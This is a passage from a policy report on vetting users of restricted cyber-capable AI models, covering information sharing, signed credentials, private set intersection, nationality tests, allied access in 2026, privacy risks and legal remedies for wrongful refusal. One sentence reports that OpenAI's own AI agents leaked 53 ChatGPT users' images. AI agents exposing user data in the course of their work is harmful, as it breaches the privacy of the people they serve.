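CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that national security agencies share threat intelligence with AI companies, but accepts that some of it would reveal classified sources or methods. This is a serious limit for user vetting, because the names of foreign intelligence officers are among those an agency would most want to keep secret.

Companies can also send information to the government. Chinese rules from 2023 require providers of generative AI to report users' misuse to the authorities, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices. Under such a rule, a company that fails to report is at fault, and an agency that ignores a good report shares the blame. As with banks, the most likely failure is that companies send too many weak reports.

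### When companies share with each other

Section 314(b) of the same act lets banks share information directly with each other. Participation is voluntary, but a bank must notify FinCEN and check that the other bank has joined too. Both are then legally protected when they share information about possible money laundering or terrorism. For example, two banks can work out that one customer has been moving stolen money between them. A bank may also use what it learns to decide whether to open or keep an account, so a customer can lose an account at one bank because another bank suspected them.

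AI companies have begun to share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its members, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed an agreement to share information about flaws in safeguards, threats such as unauthorised access to models, and dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear how exactly the agreement is used. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page dates the agreement to March 2025 and lists a progress update from February 2026. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also using the Forum to detect Chinese competitors copying their models by collecting the models' outputs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026).

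The published subjects don't include a list of refused applicants. Such a list would stop an attacker from trying one company after another, but it would also spread wrongful refusals. Suppose three companies each catch half of harmful applicants and wrongly refuse 10% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. Without sharing, a harmful person who applies to all three has an 87.5% chance of being accepted by at least one. If a refusal by one company applies at all three, that chance falls to 12.5%, but the share of harmless applicants refused by all three rises from 0.1% to about 27%. In practice the companies would often make the same mistakes, so sharing would change both figures less.

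Nuclear operators already run a shared system with some protection against this. An operator that learns something damaging about a worker must, on the same day, tell any other plant where the worker has access. Each plant's reviewer then evaluates the information and decides what to do. If an operator suspends someone only because a check is late, it can't record the suspension as a refusal, and it must remove any link between the worker and the suspension once the worker passes the check.

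AI companies could copy this by sharing what an applicant did, such as submitting a forged passport, and letting each company judge it. The next company learns almost nothing from a refusal alone, especially if the reason was an expired document or a rule that excludes freelancers.

### Proving one fact with a signed credential

A digital credential can reveal less than a plastic card. Suppose a government agency has checked a security researcher, and she wants to show an AI company that she passed without revealing the rest of her file. One common method works as follows:

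1. The agency writes down separate facts about her, such as her name, her date of birth and "passed the record check".
2. It adds a different long random number *r* to each fact *m*, and puts both through a hash function, which produces a short code *h* = *H*(*r*, *m*). Anyone who has the fact and its random number can recompute the code, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the code.
3. The agency signs the list of codes with its private key and sends the researcher the signed list, the facts and the random numbers.
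4. She gives the company the signed list, but only one fact and its random number.
5. The company recomputes that code, finds it on the list and checks the signature with the agency's public key.

The random numbers stop the company from guessing the hidden facts. The past century has only about 36,500 possible dates of birth, so without a random number a computer could try them all almost instantly.

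The agency takes no part in the last two steps, so it doesn't learn where she applied. If the signed list also includes a public key from her phone, the company can check the phone as it would a passkey, and a thief who copied only the file would fail the check. The company can download a list of cancelled credentials to see whether hers is still valid.

An AI company usually also needs her name, to check that the credential and the passport belong to the same person. The main benefit is that the company sees nothing else in the government's file, and the government doesn't learn which models she uses. Two companies that receive the same signed list could still compare copies and tell that they share a customer. The agency can prevent this by issuing her a batch of single-use credentials, or by using a type of signature that she can prove she holds without showing it.

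### Comparing two lists without showing them

A company may want to know which of its applicants are on a government list of barred people without handing over the applicants' names, and the government may not want to hand over the list. Exchanging hashed passport numbers wouldn't protect either side. A nine-digit number has only a billion possible values, so a computer could hash them all within minutes and recover the original numbers.

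A technique called private set intersection solves this by having each side scramble the entries with its own secret key. The company converts each passport number *x* into a large number *H*(*x*), raises it to a secret power *a*, and sends the result. The government raises that to its own secret power *b* and sends it back in the same order. The government also sends its own entries, each raised to *b*, and the company raises those to *a*. The order of the two steps makes no difference:

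(*H*(*x*)ᵃ)ᵇ = (*H*(*x*)ᵇ)ᵃ

A passport number on both lists therefore produces the same final value, so the company can see which applicants match. All the other entries look random because, in the arithmetic both sides use, nobody can feasibly undo the powers without the keys. The company also learns how long the government's list is, and the government learns how many applicants the company checked.

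The two sides can swap roles so that only the government sees the matches. That would suit a counterintelligence list, because the company couldn't alert a suspect by refusing them access. But if the government wants the company to act on a match, it has to send a separate instruction.

The basic method finds only exact matches, so it works better with passport numbers than with names that have several spellings. A dishonest company could also submit the passport number of anyone it was curious about. To prevent this, the government could limit the number of queries and accept only passport numbers that an identity-checking firm has signed.

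### Bad records, secret criteria and lent credentials

Neither technique corrects a bad record. If a police force never reported that a court had dismissed a charge, the agency will put a valid signature on the wrong answer. Private matching can make such an error harder to notice, because fewer people see the entry that caused it.

A signed answer also doesn't reveal an agency's secret criteria. The signature proves that the agency gave the answer, but not that it had a good reason or applied the same test to everyone. To appeal, a refused researcher would still need published grounds for refusal, like those gun buyers and pathogen workers have.

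Cryptography also can't stop a user from logging in and handing the device to someone else, since every signature will be genuine. A fingerprint reader would have caught the port worker who used his father's card, but not a cardholder who went in and did the work for him.

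## Applicants from other countries

A signed credential or a private comparison of two lists is only as useful as the records behind it, and most of the world's records are not in the United States. The US has about 4% of the world's people. Its government keeps criminal records mainly on people who have lived there, and immigration records on people who have tried to enter. An FBI search that finds nothing on an engineer in Hamburg may only mean that she has never been arrested in the US.

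Suppose 1% of applicants have a conviction that should disqualify them. If the checker's files contain 90% of those convictions, about 0.1% of the people who pass will have one. If the files contain only 2%, which is plausible for applicants abroad, 0.98% of those who pass will have one, so the check makes almost no difference. A government service that answers "proceed" in both cases would mislead the AI company. The service needs a separate answer for people it has too few records to assess.

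### Three applicants

| Applicant | Who has useful records | What an American record check would miss |
|---|---|---|
| An Indian engineer who has worked in Ohio for six years | US immigration, police and credit agencies; her employer | Anything she did before she moved |
| The security team at a German utility | German police and courts; the utility | Nearly everything except sanctions and intelligence files |
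| A researcher in a country where war destroyed the court archives | Perhaps only colleagues who know her work | Nearly everything, and no other government can fill the gap |

The engineer is the easiest of the three to check, although a nationality rule would exclude her first. The utility's identity and purpose are also clear, since a firm that runs power stations has an obvious reason to test them. But its team might include a Turkish citizen and a Ukrainian refugee, whose earlier records are in neither Germany nor the US. The researcher's missing records aren't evidence about her character, but they make it easier for an impostor to claim the same background.

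### What the legal tools test

An American company that releases source code or controlled technical information to a foreign person in the US is exporting it, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *15 C.F.R. § 734.13*. Lawyers call this a deemed export. The company needs a licence if it would need one to send the same material to that person's home country. Officials judge the application by their policy for that country, according to *Activities That Are Not Deemed Reexports* by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls.

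The home country is generally the one where the person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Export FAQs*, which date from before 2013. If the Indian engineer had become a permanent resident of the UK before moving to Ohio, the rule would treat her as British. The rule stops applying to her the day she gets a US green card, although her contacts and intentions haven't changed.

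Another example in the FAQs depends on a person's current employer, which is better evidence of risk than nationality. A company wants to share technology with an Indian engineer who used to work for an organisation on the Entity List, a US list of organisations that need a licence to receive certain exports. The company can treat him like any other Indian citizen. But if he is only on sabbatical from that organisation, the company needs a licence to share any technology covered by the export rules, because he still works there.

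A company can break the deemed-export rule without any sign of misuse. In 2004 the Californian company New Focus paid a $200,000 penalty over unlicensed shipments of amplifiers. Its internal investigation had also found that two Iranian employees and one Chinese employee saw controlled manufacturing technology without a licence, according to FindLaw's *Bureau of Information and Security Announces Final Penalty Guidance Rule*.

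This rule suits an AI company's engineers, who may work with source code, better than it suits customers who only exchange text with a model. The June 2026 directive applied a nationality test to customers too. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that such a control can cover foreign staff who never log in to the model, for example when an internal tool sends their code to it. A customer would then have to know the nationality of everyone whose work passes through the model.

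*Sanctions lists* show whether a government has already named a person or organisation. The US Treasury's main list also covers companies in which listed people own at least half, directly or indirectly. Suppose a listed man owns 60% of a Cypriot holding company, which owns 60% of a German software firm. His share of the firm is 36%, but the Treasury still treats the firm as blocked because he has a majority at each step. Screening against such lists turns away fewer harmless people than a rule about a whole country, but a front company registered last month won't be on them.

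AI companies have their own *country and ownership bans*. In September 2025 Anthropic barred organisations controlled by owners in places where it doesn't sell its products, such as China. The ban covers any organisation majority-owned by companies based there, wherever it operates. Anthropic can use this rule to screen applicants by who controls them, but only if it can find out who the owners are.

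### The case for and against nationality tests

The security case for a nationality test is that a government can force applicants to help it even if they mean no harm. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to assist the state's intelligence work. Under separate rules from 2021, a company that makes network products must report security flaws in them to a ministry within 48 hours. If a Chinese router manufacturer used a restricted model to find a flaw in its own product, it would have to tell the government, perhaps before it had a fix. Officials can also threaten an applicant's relatives. An interview wouldn't reveal these risks, because the applicant has no harmful plan to hide.

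This is a strong argument for asking who can put pressure on an applicant, but nationality is a poor measure of that. A German citizen who works for a state-owned firm in Shanghai is probably more exposed to Chinese pressure than a Chinese citizen who has settled in Ohio with her family. Intelligence services also recruit foreigners. Aldrich Ames, who spied for the Soviet Union, and Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba, were both American and would have passed a nationality test. US officials objected to a South Korean telecommunications provider in the Mythos programme because they were worried about its links to China.

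Even when nationality predicts risk, banning all applicants from a country can turn away many harmless people. Suppose one in 1,000 applicants from a rival country secretly works for its intelligence service, compared with one in 100,000 from elsewhere. The risk is a hundred times higher, but a ban would still refuse 999 harmless applicants for each agent. That is too many for basic defensive tools, but a government could reasonably accept it for a model that can attack power grids.

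Whoever vets applicants would do better to look at their ties than to rely on their passports. The Commerce Department already does this when someone's status under the deemed-export rule is uncertain, examining their family, professional, financial and employment ties. That takes much longer than reading a passport, so it is practical only for the highest tiers.

Foreign customers have a similar worry about the US. American law lets the government compel American companies to hand over data, and a foreign utility that tests its systems with a model hosted by an American company gives that company a list of its weaknesses. The utility also has to trust that the US government won't cut off its access in the middle of the work.

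### What mutual recognition would take

Allied governments already rely on each other's vetting to protect secrets. Under NATO's security rules and many bilateral agreements, each government investigates its own citizens and confirms to the other that a person holds a clearance, without having to send the file. A German authority could similarly confirm that the utility's engineers had passed a check, and an American company could accept that confirmation.

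To rely on each other's vetting, governments would have to agree on a minimum check and each name one office that can vouch for applicants. They would also need to tell each other promptly when they withdraw an approval, and let partners test how well they carry out the checks. Existing agreements protect classified government information, so they would need new terms to cover a commercial model.

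They would also need a rule for people who live outside their own country. Residence is often a better basis than citizenship, because investigators need a history they can examine. Britain normally expects about five years' residence in the UK for Security Check clearance and ten for the more intensive Developed Vetting. Under the five-year standard, the US could vet the Indian engineer in Ohio, and Germany could vet the utility's Turkish employee if he had lived there long enough.

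In the US, Executive Order 12968, from 1995, lets an agency give a foreigner who can't get a clearance but has special expertise limited access to classified information for a specific project. The information can't be more sensitive than what the US would release to that person's country, and investigators must be able to examine the past ten years of the person's life.

An AI company could copy the one-project limit and give the researcher in the third example access in a workspace it hosts, with a named sponsor and close monitoring. But the ten-year condition would exclude her, so the company would have to drop it and rely on the sponsor and monitoring instead. That seems acceptable for moderately risky capabilities, but for the most dangerous ones she would probably have to work through an institution that already has access.

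Criminal records are easier to exchange within Europe than across the Atlantic. Since 2012, the EU's member states have linked their national criminal registers. If a Spanish court convicts a German citizen, Spain notifies Germany, so a German check should find convictions from across the EU. The US isn't part of that system, but it has agreements with many allies that let each side check the other's fingerprint records for a match. Those agreements exist to fight serious crime and terrorism, not to vet AI companies' customers.

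Under Article 10 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company can process data on criminal convictions only under the control of an official authority, or where EU or national law allows it with safeguards. The applicant's consent isn't enough by itself. Under Article 48, an order from a foreign authority doesn't by itself justify sending personal data abroad. An American AI company therefore probably couldn't require every German applicant to upload a police certificate. If a German office did the check and sent only the result, much less data would cross the border, but an agreement or a law would still have to authorise the arrangement.

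### How allies got access in 2026

American companies have chosen who can use their restricted models, often in consultation with the US government. Allied governments have lobbied, tested models and negotiated for their own organisations, but none is known to select the users itself.

The UK gained early access to Mythos as a tester when its AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested it in April, according to the UK government's *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026* (2026). That month, Crowdfund Insider's *UK Government in Discussions with Anthropic for Limited Access to Claude Mythos* (2026) reported talks on giving British firms supervised access through the institute. This arrangement would have been closer to government selection than anything else an ally is known to have discussed.

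Japan went through diplomatic channels. On 12 May US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the Japanese finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, that the Japanese government and Japanese companies would get access to Mythos within two weeks, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Seen Obtaining Access to Mythos AI Model Soon*. On 29 May Katayama was still waiting and said that "it sometimes turns into four weeks". On 2 June, three weeks after Bessent's statement, she announced that the government and several financial institutions had access (Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access*).

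OpenAI had meanwhile given some Japanese financial institutions GPT-5.5-Cyber, in coordination with the US government. According to the Financial Services Agency's transcript of the 29 May press conference, *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026), Katayama understood the American approach as setting a threshold of trustworthiness and admitting organisations that meet it. Katayama declined to name the banks because they were OpenAI's customers and the matter was between private parties. So the Japanese government helped make access possible, but had no obvious part in choosing which institutions received it.

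These Japanese organisations were among about 150 that Anthropic added to Project Glasswing on 2 June. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* says that the added organisations were based in more than 15 countries and each had to meet the company's security requirements. It also says that Anthropic worked with the US government and others before the expansion. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* reproduces a press list of 14 of the countries, which includes Germany, India and South Korea but no country in Africa or Latin America.

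Ten days later, the export directive interrupted the programme. Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that some early testers, including the American firms Dragos and Cisco, kept the older preview version, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was cut off. When the controls ended, Mythos 5 at first remained available only to approved US organisations (Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*).

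ENISA got Mythos 5 in September, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos. It got OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The directive wasn't the only cause of the delay, because before it the two sides were still working out how to make access secure at the European end, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. In September, neither ENISA nor the British institute had the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine.

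Political pressure may have helped. Thirty members of the European Parliament called for ENISA to get access. The European Commission said it would use its powers under the AI Act to get access to Mythos if necessary, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. But those powers only let a regulator evaluate a model and don't entitle a German utility to use it.

The European Commission wants to make access for such users more predictable. Its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, published in July 2026, promises a "Blueprint" by the end of the year, written with ENISA. The Blueprint is meant to set criteria for different kinds of organisation, including public authorities, operators of critical infrastructure and researchers, and to describe how to identify them. It should also set out what the EU will do if a company or a foreign government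 withdraws access. The Commission may explore buying access jointly with member states.

The Blueprint will be guidance and won't put new duties on AI companies, so Anthropic or OpenAI could ignore it. It could still be useful if it gives them a list of European organisations whose identity and security somebody has already checked. The EU would then vouch for applicants, and the company would still decide whom to accept. If the German utility wanted to test its own grid with Anthropic's highest tier, American officials would have a say whatever the EU recommended, because they review those applications too.

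### What exclusion costs

Defenders without access may know that a problem exists but not where it is. Euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank asked for access to Mythos after learning that it had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments use every day. No European institution could see the findings at the time, according to The Next Web.

Those without access still get some protection when others have it. The first 50 or so Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and when a partner fixes widely used software, its other users can install the fix too. These fixes help a utility less when the flaw is in its own control software or in how it connected its systems. Nobody has published an estimate of how many attacks on allies earlier access would have prevented.

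Weak allied defences can also hurt the US. Ferren, a former Defense Department cyber strategist, points out in *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* that American military bases in Japan depend on local power, water and communications. Ferren wants wide access for defenders even if some attackers get access too. This is reasonable for tools that find and repair flaws, but harder to defend for the tools that do the most to help someone carry out an attack.

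The other drawback is that users may switch to models with downloadable weights, which no foreign government can turn off. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that one such family, Alibaba's Qwen, is the most downloaded on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Singapore's national AI programme builds on Qwen, and Huawei markets DeepSeek's models to customers in Africa and Latin America.

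The evidence that restrictions caused this is much weaker. People also choose open models because they are cheap and easy to adapt, and a count of downloads doesn't show how many users would otherwise have applied for Mythos. Some of the projects RUSI cites began before the June directive, including Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America that Chile's president announced in February. Two weeks after the directive, a Japanese company and a Chinese one launched cybersecurity models that they said matched Anthropic's, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese and Japanese companies launch AI models* (2026). Both companies must have started work well before the directive, so at most it changed when they launched the models and how they marketed them.

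Government policy shows clearer signs of change. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly told other G7 leaders that the directive showed the danger of relying on American models. In its plan, the Commission warns that Europe could remain dependent on systems "that others can suddenly switch off", as quoted in The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems*. The Commission also encourages organisations to use AI they can already get, including open-source models where appropriate, to look for flaws. None of this shows how many allied companies have switched. To find out, the Commission could ask organisations that an American company refused, or cut off in June, what they used instead.

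## Privacy, wrongful refusal and appeal

Vetting can harm the people a company approves as well as those it refuses. An approved security researcher has handed over her passport and described her work, and the company may store everything she asks the model. The damage these records could do depends on who holds them. A researcher the company refuses may never learn what counted against her.

### What a company and a government could each do with the data

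An AI company that verifies a user's name can link it to their private conversations. A security researcher's conversations may describe flaws that her client hasn't repaired yet, so someone who stole them would get a list of targets as well as her personal details. *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that an AI service called 302.ai left more than 144,000 chat logs containing personal information open to outsiders, though nobody confirmed malicious access. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026) reports that the company declined to say whether the images identified real people.

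A government that receives a request for access can link it to police, immigration and intelligence files. Officials can then act on what they find by questioning the user, refusing her a visa or taking away her security clearance. The worst a company can usually do is close her account and report her.

Governments also lose data. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) disclosed that hackers had stolen background investigation records on 21.5 million people. About 19.7 million had applied for an investigation, and most of the other 1.8 million were applicants' spouses or partners. The hackers also took 5.6 million people's fingerprints, which, unlike passwords, cannot be changed. In 2022 OPM and a contractor settled the resulting lawsuits for $63 million, less than $3 per person whose records were stolen.

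Combining the two kinds of record would be more dangerous than keeping either alone. A foreign intelligence service that stole both could look for an engineer with large debts who is testing a power company's defences, and read what she had found. An official with access to both could search them for reasons unrelated to security, such as finding out what the government's critics had been asking. Companies and governments therefore have a strong reason to exchange single answers, perhaps through signed credentials, instead of whole files.

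### When US authorities can obtain company records

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 covers most requests from investigators to companies that store people's messages. Investigators can get basic account details, such as a name and email address, with a subpoena, which often needs no judge's approval. To read the messages, they generally need a warrant, which requires persuading a judge that they will probably find evidence of a crime.

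*Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) argues that prompts and replies count as messages under the act. Federal investigators seem to agree. A Homeland Security agent cited the act when applying for a warrant to OpenAI, and the FBI used a warrant to get a suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot.

Identity proofing makes a subpoena more useful to investigators, because the name on a vetted account belongs to a real person who has shown a passport. The ID images may also be easier to obtain than the prompts. Anthropic leaves the images with Persona, its verification vendor, and they are not messages, so a subpoena may well be enough to obtain them.

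Government requests for user data are still rare but rising. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists a total of 794 in the first half of 2026, up from 309 in the previous six months. Of the 794, 146 were for content, 620 were for other account data and 28 were emergency requests. In the earlier period, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 content requests but only one of ten emergency requests. Anthropic received 22 legal demands for user data in the second half of 2025 and provided data for nine. These totals exclude national security demands, which Anthropic reports a year late and only as a range, which was 0 to 99 for 2024.

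Companies can also disclose some data without a court order. In response to a government request, OpenAI (2025) does so only if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. Anthropic's privacy policy has been broader since July 2026, allowing disclosure that the company believes is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm, address illegal activity or enforce its terms. ConductAtlas's side-by-side comparison shows that the old policy already let Anthropic assist government investigations. However, Anthropic's help page on ID checks promises that verification data goes only to Persona and Anthropic except under valid legal process, so an applicant may not know whether that promise or the broader privacy policy applies to her passport.

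The law also lets a company disclose messages with the user's consent. A vetting scheme could make that consent a condition of access, and the warrant requirement would then do little to protect approved users.

Police can also start with a prompt and ask who wrote it. According to Pfefferkorn, the Homeland Security warrant sought one account that had entered a particular prompt, which suggests that OpenAI could list every account that had entered it. If police asked who had requested an exploit for a certain hospital system, many of the vetted users listed would be people whose job was to test that system.

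The Constitution may limit such searches. In Chatrie v. United States, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in June 2026 that police conduct a search when they obtain a person's phone location records from a company, according to WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026). The user was protected even though he had shared the data with the company. But the Court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant in the case was reasonable (Wisconsin State Public Defender, *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy*, 2026). Perkins Coie, a law firm, calls constitutional protection for chatbot conversations an open question, and a ruling about location records doesn't settle it.

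### How European law differs

The American rules above mainly limit what the government can take from a company. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation also limits what the company may do with personal data. A European applicant can ask what data Anthropic or OpenAI holds about her, have errors corrected and often have the data deleted. Anthropic's policy is to answer within a month, or within three months if the request is complex. The US has no equivalent federal law, though some states have narrower ones. Illinois, for example, lets people sue companies that scan their faces without written consent.

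The regulation also restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Where the law permits such a decision, the person can usually demand that a human review it. In 2023 the EU's top court held that a credit agency's automated score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply if an AI company refuses everyone whom its vendor's software rejects. It is less clear whether losing access to a restricted model is a significant enough effect, although it may be for a freelancer whose work depends on the model.

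These rights are much weaker against governments, because the regulation doesn't apply to member states' national security work. A German applicant might therefore learn more about a refusal by an American company's software than about one that a German intelligence service requested.

### What the Persona episode established

In February 2026, researchers led by someone who publishes as vmfunc found readable source code from Persona on the open internet. The discovery alarmed many Anthropic and OpenAI users because both companies use Persona. The clearest record of the dispute is vmfunc (2026), *the watchers, pt. 2*, which reproduces the researcher's emails with Persona's chief executive, Rick Song. Harris (2026), *Post-incident review*, written by Persona's security director, gives the company's account.

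| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Anyone could read the source code of Persona's web pages on a test site | The researchers found 2,456 files, and Persona confirmed it |
| Persona's software can run 269 kinds of check, including comparing faces with those of politicians | The code lists them; Persona says no customer uses them all |
| Persona had run a watchlist service for OpenAI since November 2023 | Public certificate records show the server's name and dates, and Song confirmed the service |
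| That service compared only names, birth dates and countries with sanctions and warning lists, and stored nothing | Song's word |
| Persona sent OpenAI users' data to financial crime agencies | An inference from a feature in the code; Song denied it |
| Persona had ties to a surveillance tool used by US immigration officers | An inference from a shared codename; the researchers found no reference to the tool in the code |

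Nobody has shown that the site exposed any user's data. Some news reports were unclear about this, including The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*, which describes the exposed files as Persona data. Persona took the site down 24 minutes after its security team learned of the researchers' post, but the code had been there for 12 days. Harris admits that Persona had no clear policy on exposing such files and no automatic alert for it.

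In 2025, before the Persona episode, hackers obtained the government IDs of more than 70,000 users of the chat platform Discord through a different vendor, a customer support contractor, as Gioino (2026) reports in *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software*. Outsourcing identity checks therefore carries a real risk of ID theft, although the Persona episode isn't an example of it.

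Song also wrote in the emails that more than 99% of matches against watchlists and lists of politicians are false positives. He was explaining why Persona sells a feature to dismiss them, so he had a reason to stress the problem. But if he is right and 1% of 50,000 applicants match a name on a list, a company that refused all 500 would turn away at least 495 people who weren't on the list.

### When a name matches a terrorist's

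Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in California in 2011. The dealer ordered a credit report from TransUnion, one of the three big American credit agencies, which listed his name as a match for one on the Treasury's list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other sanctioned people. The dealer refused to sell him the car, and his wife bought it instead. TransUnion had compared only first and last names, although checking dates of birth would have ruled out many false matches.

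Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with the same kind of alert in their files. A jury awarded them more than $60 million, which an appeals court reduced to about $40 million. In TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that only people who had suffered concrete harm could claim damages in federal court. TransUnion had sent businesses misleading reports about 1,853 of the 8,185, so those people could sue over its careless matching. The other 6,332 could not, because TransUnion had kept their alerts in its own files.

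An applicant would probably meet that test if an AI company refused her because of such an alert, but probably not if no company had seen the false alert yet, even though it could lead to a refusal the next time she applies. Federal lawsuits therefore do little to make vendors correct bad matches before they cause a refusal. Regulators or contracts would have to do that, for example by requiring vendors to compare birth dates and passport numbers before reporting a match.

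### The no-fly list and secret grounds

A government list can contain the same kinds of error, and secrecy makes them harder to find. In 2004 an FBI agent filled in a form the wrong way round and put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, on the US no-fly list. Police handcuffed her at San Francisco airport in January 2005. The agent learned of his mistake only in 2013, when her lawyers questioned him. By then the government had spent years fighting her lawsuit, partly by arguing that the reason for her listing was secret.

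Courts have since required somewhat more openness. In Latif v. Holder (2014), 13 Americans challenged a complaints process in which the government wouldn't tell them whether or why they were on the list. A federal judge in Oregon ruled that the process violated their right to fair procedures, known as due process. The judge weighed the harm the restriction did to them, the risk of mistakes and how far added safeguards would reduce it, and the government's interest in security. This is the usual test in US law, and it favours safeguards that prevent many errors without weakening security much.

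Under the government's revised process, Americans who were denied boarding can learn whether they are on the No Fly List and, where security allows, get an unclassified summary of the reasons. In Kashem v. Barr (2019), an appeals court accepted this process for the remaining plaintiffs, although they had to contest their listing without seeing all the reasons or evidence and without a live hearing.

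Officials also can't always end a lawsuit by taking the person's name off a list. In FBI v. Fikre (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously allowed an American to continue his case after the government removed him from the No Fly List, because it hadn't shown that it wouldn't put him back for the same reasons. If officials ordered an AI user's access cut off and wouldn't explain why, she could make a similar argument even after getting it back.

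### Who can challenge a refusal

The US Constitution limits governments, so a researcher whom Anthropic refuses on its own judgement generally has no constitutional claim. The programme's terms usually let the company refuse, and discrimination law helps only if she can show that it refused her for a forbidden reason, such as race. If the company relied on a consumer report, such as one from TransUnion, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to tell her so and name the agency, and she can then dispute errors in the report. It is unsettled whether the Act covers an identity vendor's results.

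An applicant refused by the government could bring a due process claim, but a court would first ask whether the refusal had deprived them of liberty or property. Plaintiffs who challenged their placement on the no-fly list met this test because courts recognise a liberty to travel. A first-time applicant for an exploit-writing model probably has no comparable right, unless Congress passes a law that guarantees access to everyone who meets certain conditions.

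An organisation that already has access is in a better legal position than a new applicant. In Ralls v. CFIUS (2014), a Chinese-owned company had bought wind farm projects near a US Navy site, and the president ordered it to sell them. An appeals court held that the company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it, because it already owned the projects. A contract for model access might also count as property, though less clearly than a wind farm does.

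US courts may consider whether officials discriminated against someone, but they seldom decide whether that person was really a security risk. In Department of the Navy v. Egan (1988), the Supreme Court said that nobody has a right to a security clearance, and that courts shouldn't review the reasons for refusing one unless Congress tells them to. Later that year, in Webster v. Doe, it let a dismissed CIA employee bring constitutional claims.

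When officials informally ask a company to refuse someone, that person may have no effective remedy against the officials or the company. The Supreme Court held in NRA v. Vullo (2024) that officials can't coerce private firms into punishing speech the officials dislike. But in Murthy v. Missouri, decided a month later, it ruled that social media users lacked standing to sue because they couldn't show that government pressure, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused their posts to be removed. A refused AI applicant would face the same problem of proof, since she wouldn't normally see the messages between officials and the company.

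Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) gives the example of a government that grants one party's national committee early access to a model before an election and denies it to the other. The think tank, a critic of the administration, offers no evidence that this has happened. But outsiders couldn't tell if it did, because neither the list nor the criteria are published.

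### Is approval to use a model approval to seek information?

One objection to vetting is that people would need permission to learn things from a model. The Supreme Court struck down a milder requirement in Lamont v. Postmaster General (1965). The law made Americans return a card to the post office before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Anyone who returned the card got their mail, but the Court thought having to ask officials for it would deter people. A virologist might likewise avoid asking about a controversial experiment if the question would be stored under her verified name.

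Licensing raises a further problem if officials can refuse at will. In Bernstein v. Department of Justice (1999), an appeals panel struck down export licensing for encryption source code because officials had too much discretion and applicants lacked prompt access to a court. The court later withdrew the panel's decision so that it could rehear the case, but never reheard it because the government relaxed the rules. The decision therefore isn't binding, but its concerns apply closely to unpublished criteria for vetting AI customers.

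The main reply is that a working exploit not only conveys information but also breaks into a computer, so a court can treat a rule against supplying it as a rule about what the code does. A federal appeals court used similar reasoning in 2001 to uphold an order against posting a program that removed copy protection from DVDs. In Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010), the Supreme Court let Congress ban giving listed terrorist groups training and expert advice, even on peaceful dispute resolution. In 2025 it upheld a Texas law that makes visitors to pornographic websites prove their age, so an ID check before reading something isn't always unconstitutional.

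Courts also haven't settled whether a model's replies are speech. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule that a chatbot's output is speech at an early stage of a case against the company Character.AI. Either way, the First Amendment doesn't oblige a private company to answer anyone's questions.

The objection is therefore weak against a company's own programme, and against a government rule limited to tools such as working exploits. It is much stronger against a rule that makes people explain to officials why they want to read about biology. It also gets stronger as a rule covers more people. The GUARD Act, a child-safety bill that a Senate committee approved 22–0 in April 2026, would require users of almost every chatbot to prove their age. According to IBTimes UK's *What Is GUARD Act?* (2026), the industry group NetChoice objects that the ID data would create "honeypots" for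 hackers, and the bill has no clear process for correcting mistakes. Vetting for restricted capabilities affects far fewer people and questions, provided that companies and governments don't keep extending it to ordinary models.

### What a fair procedure would include

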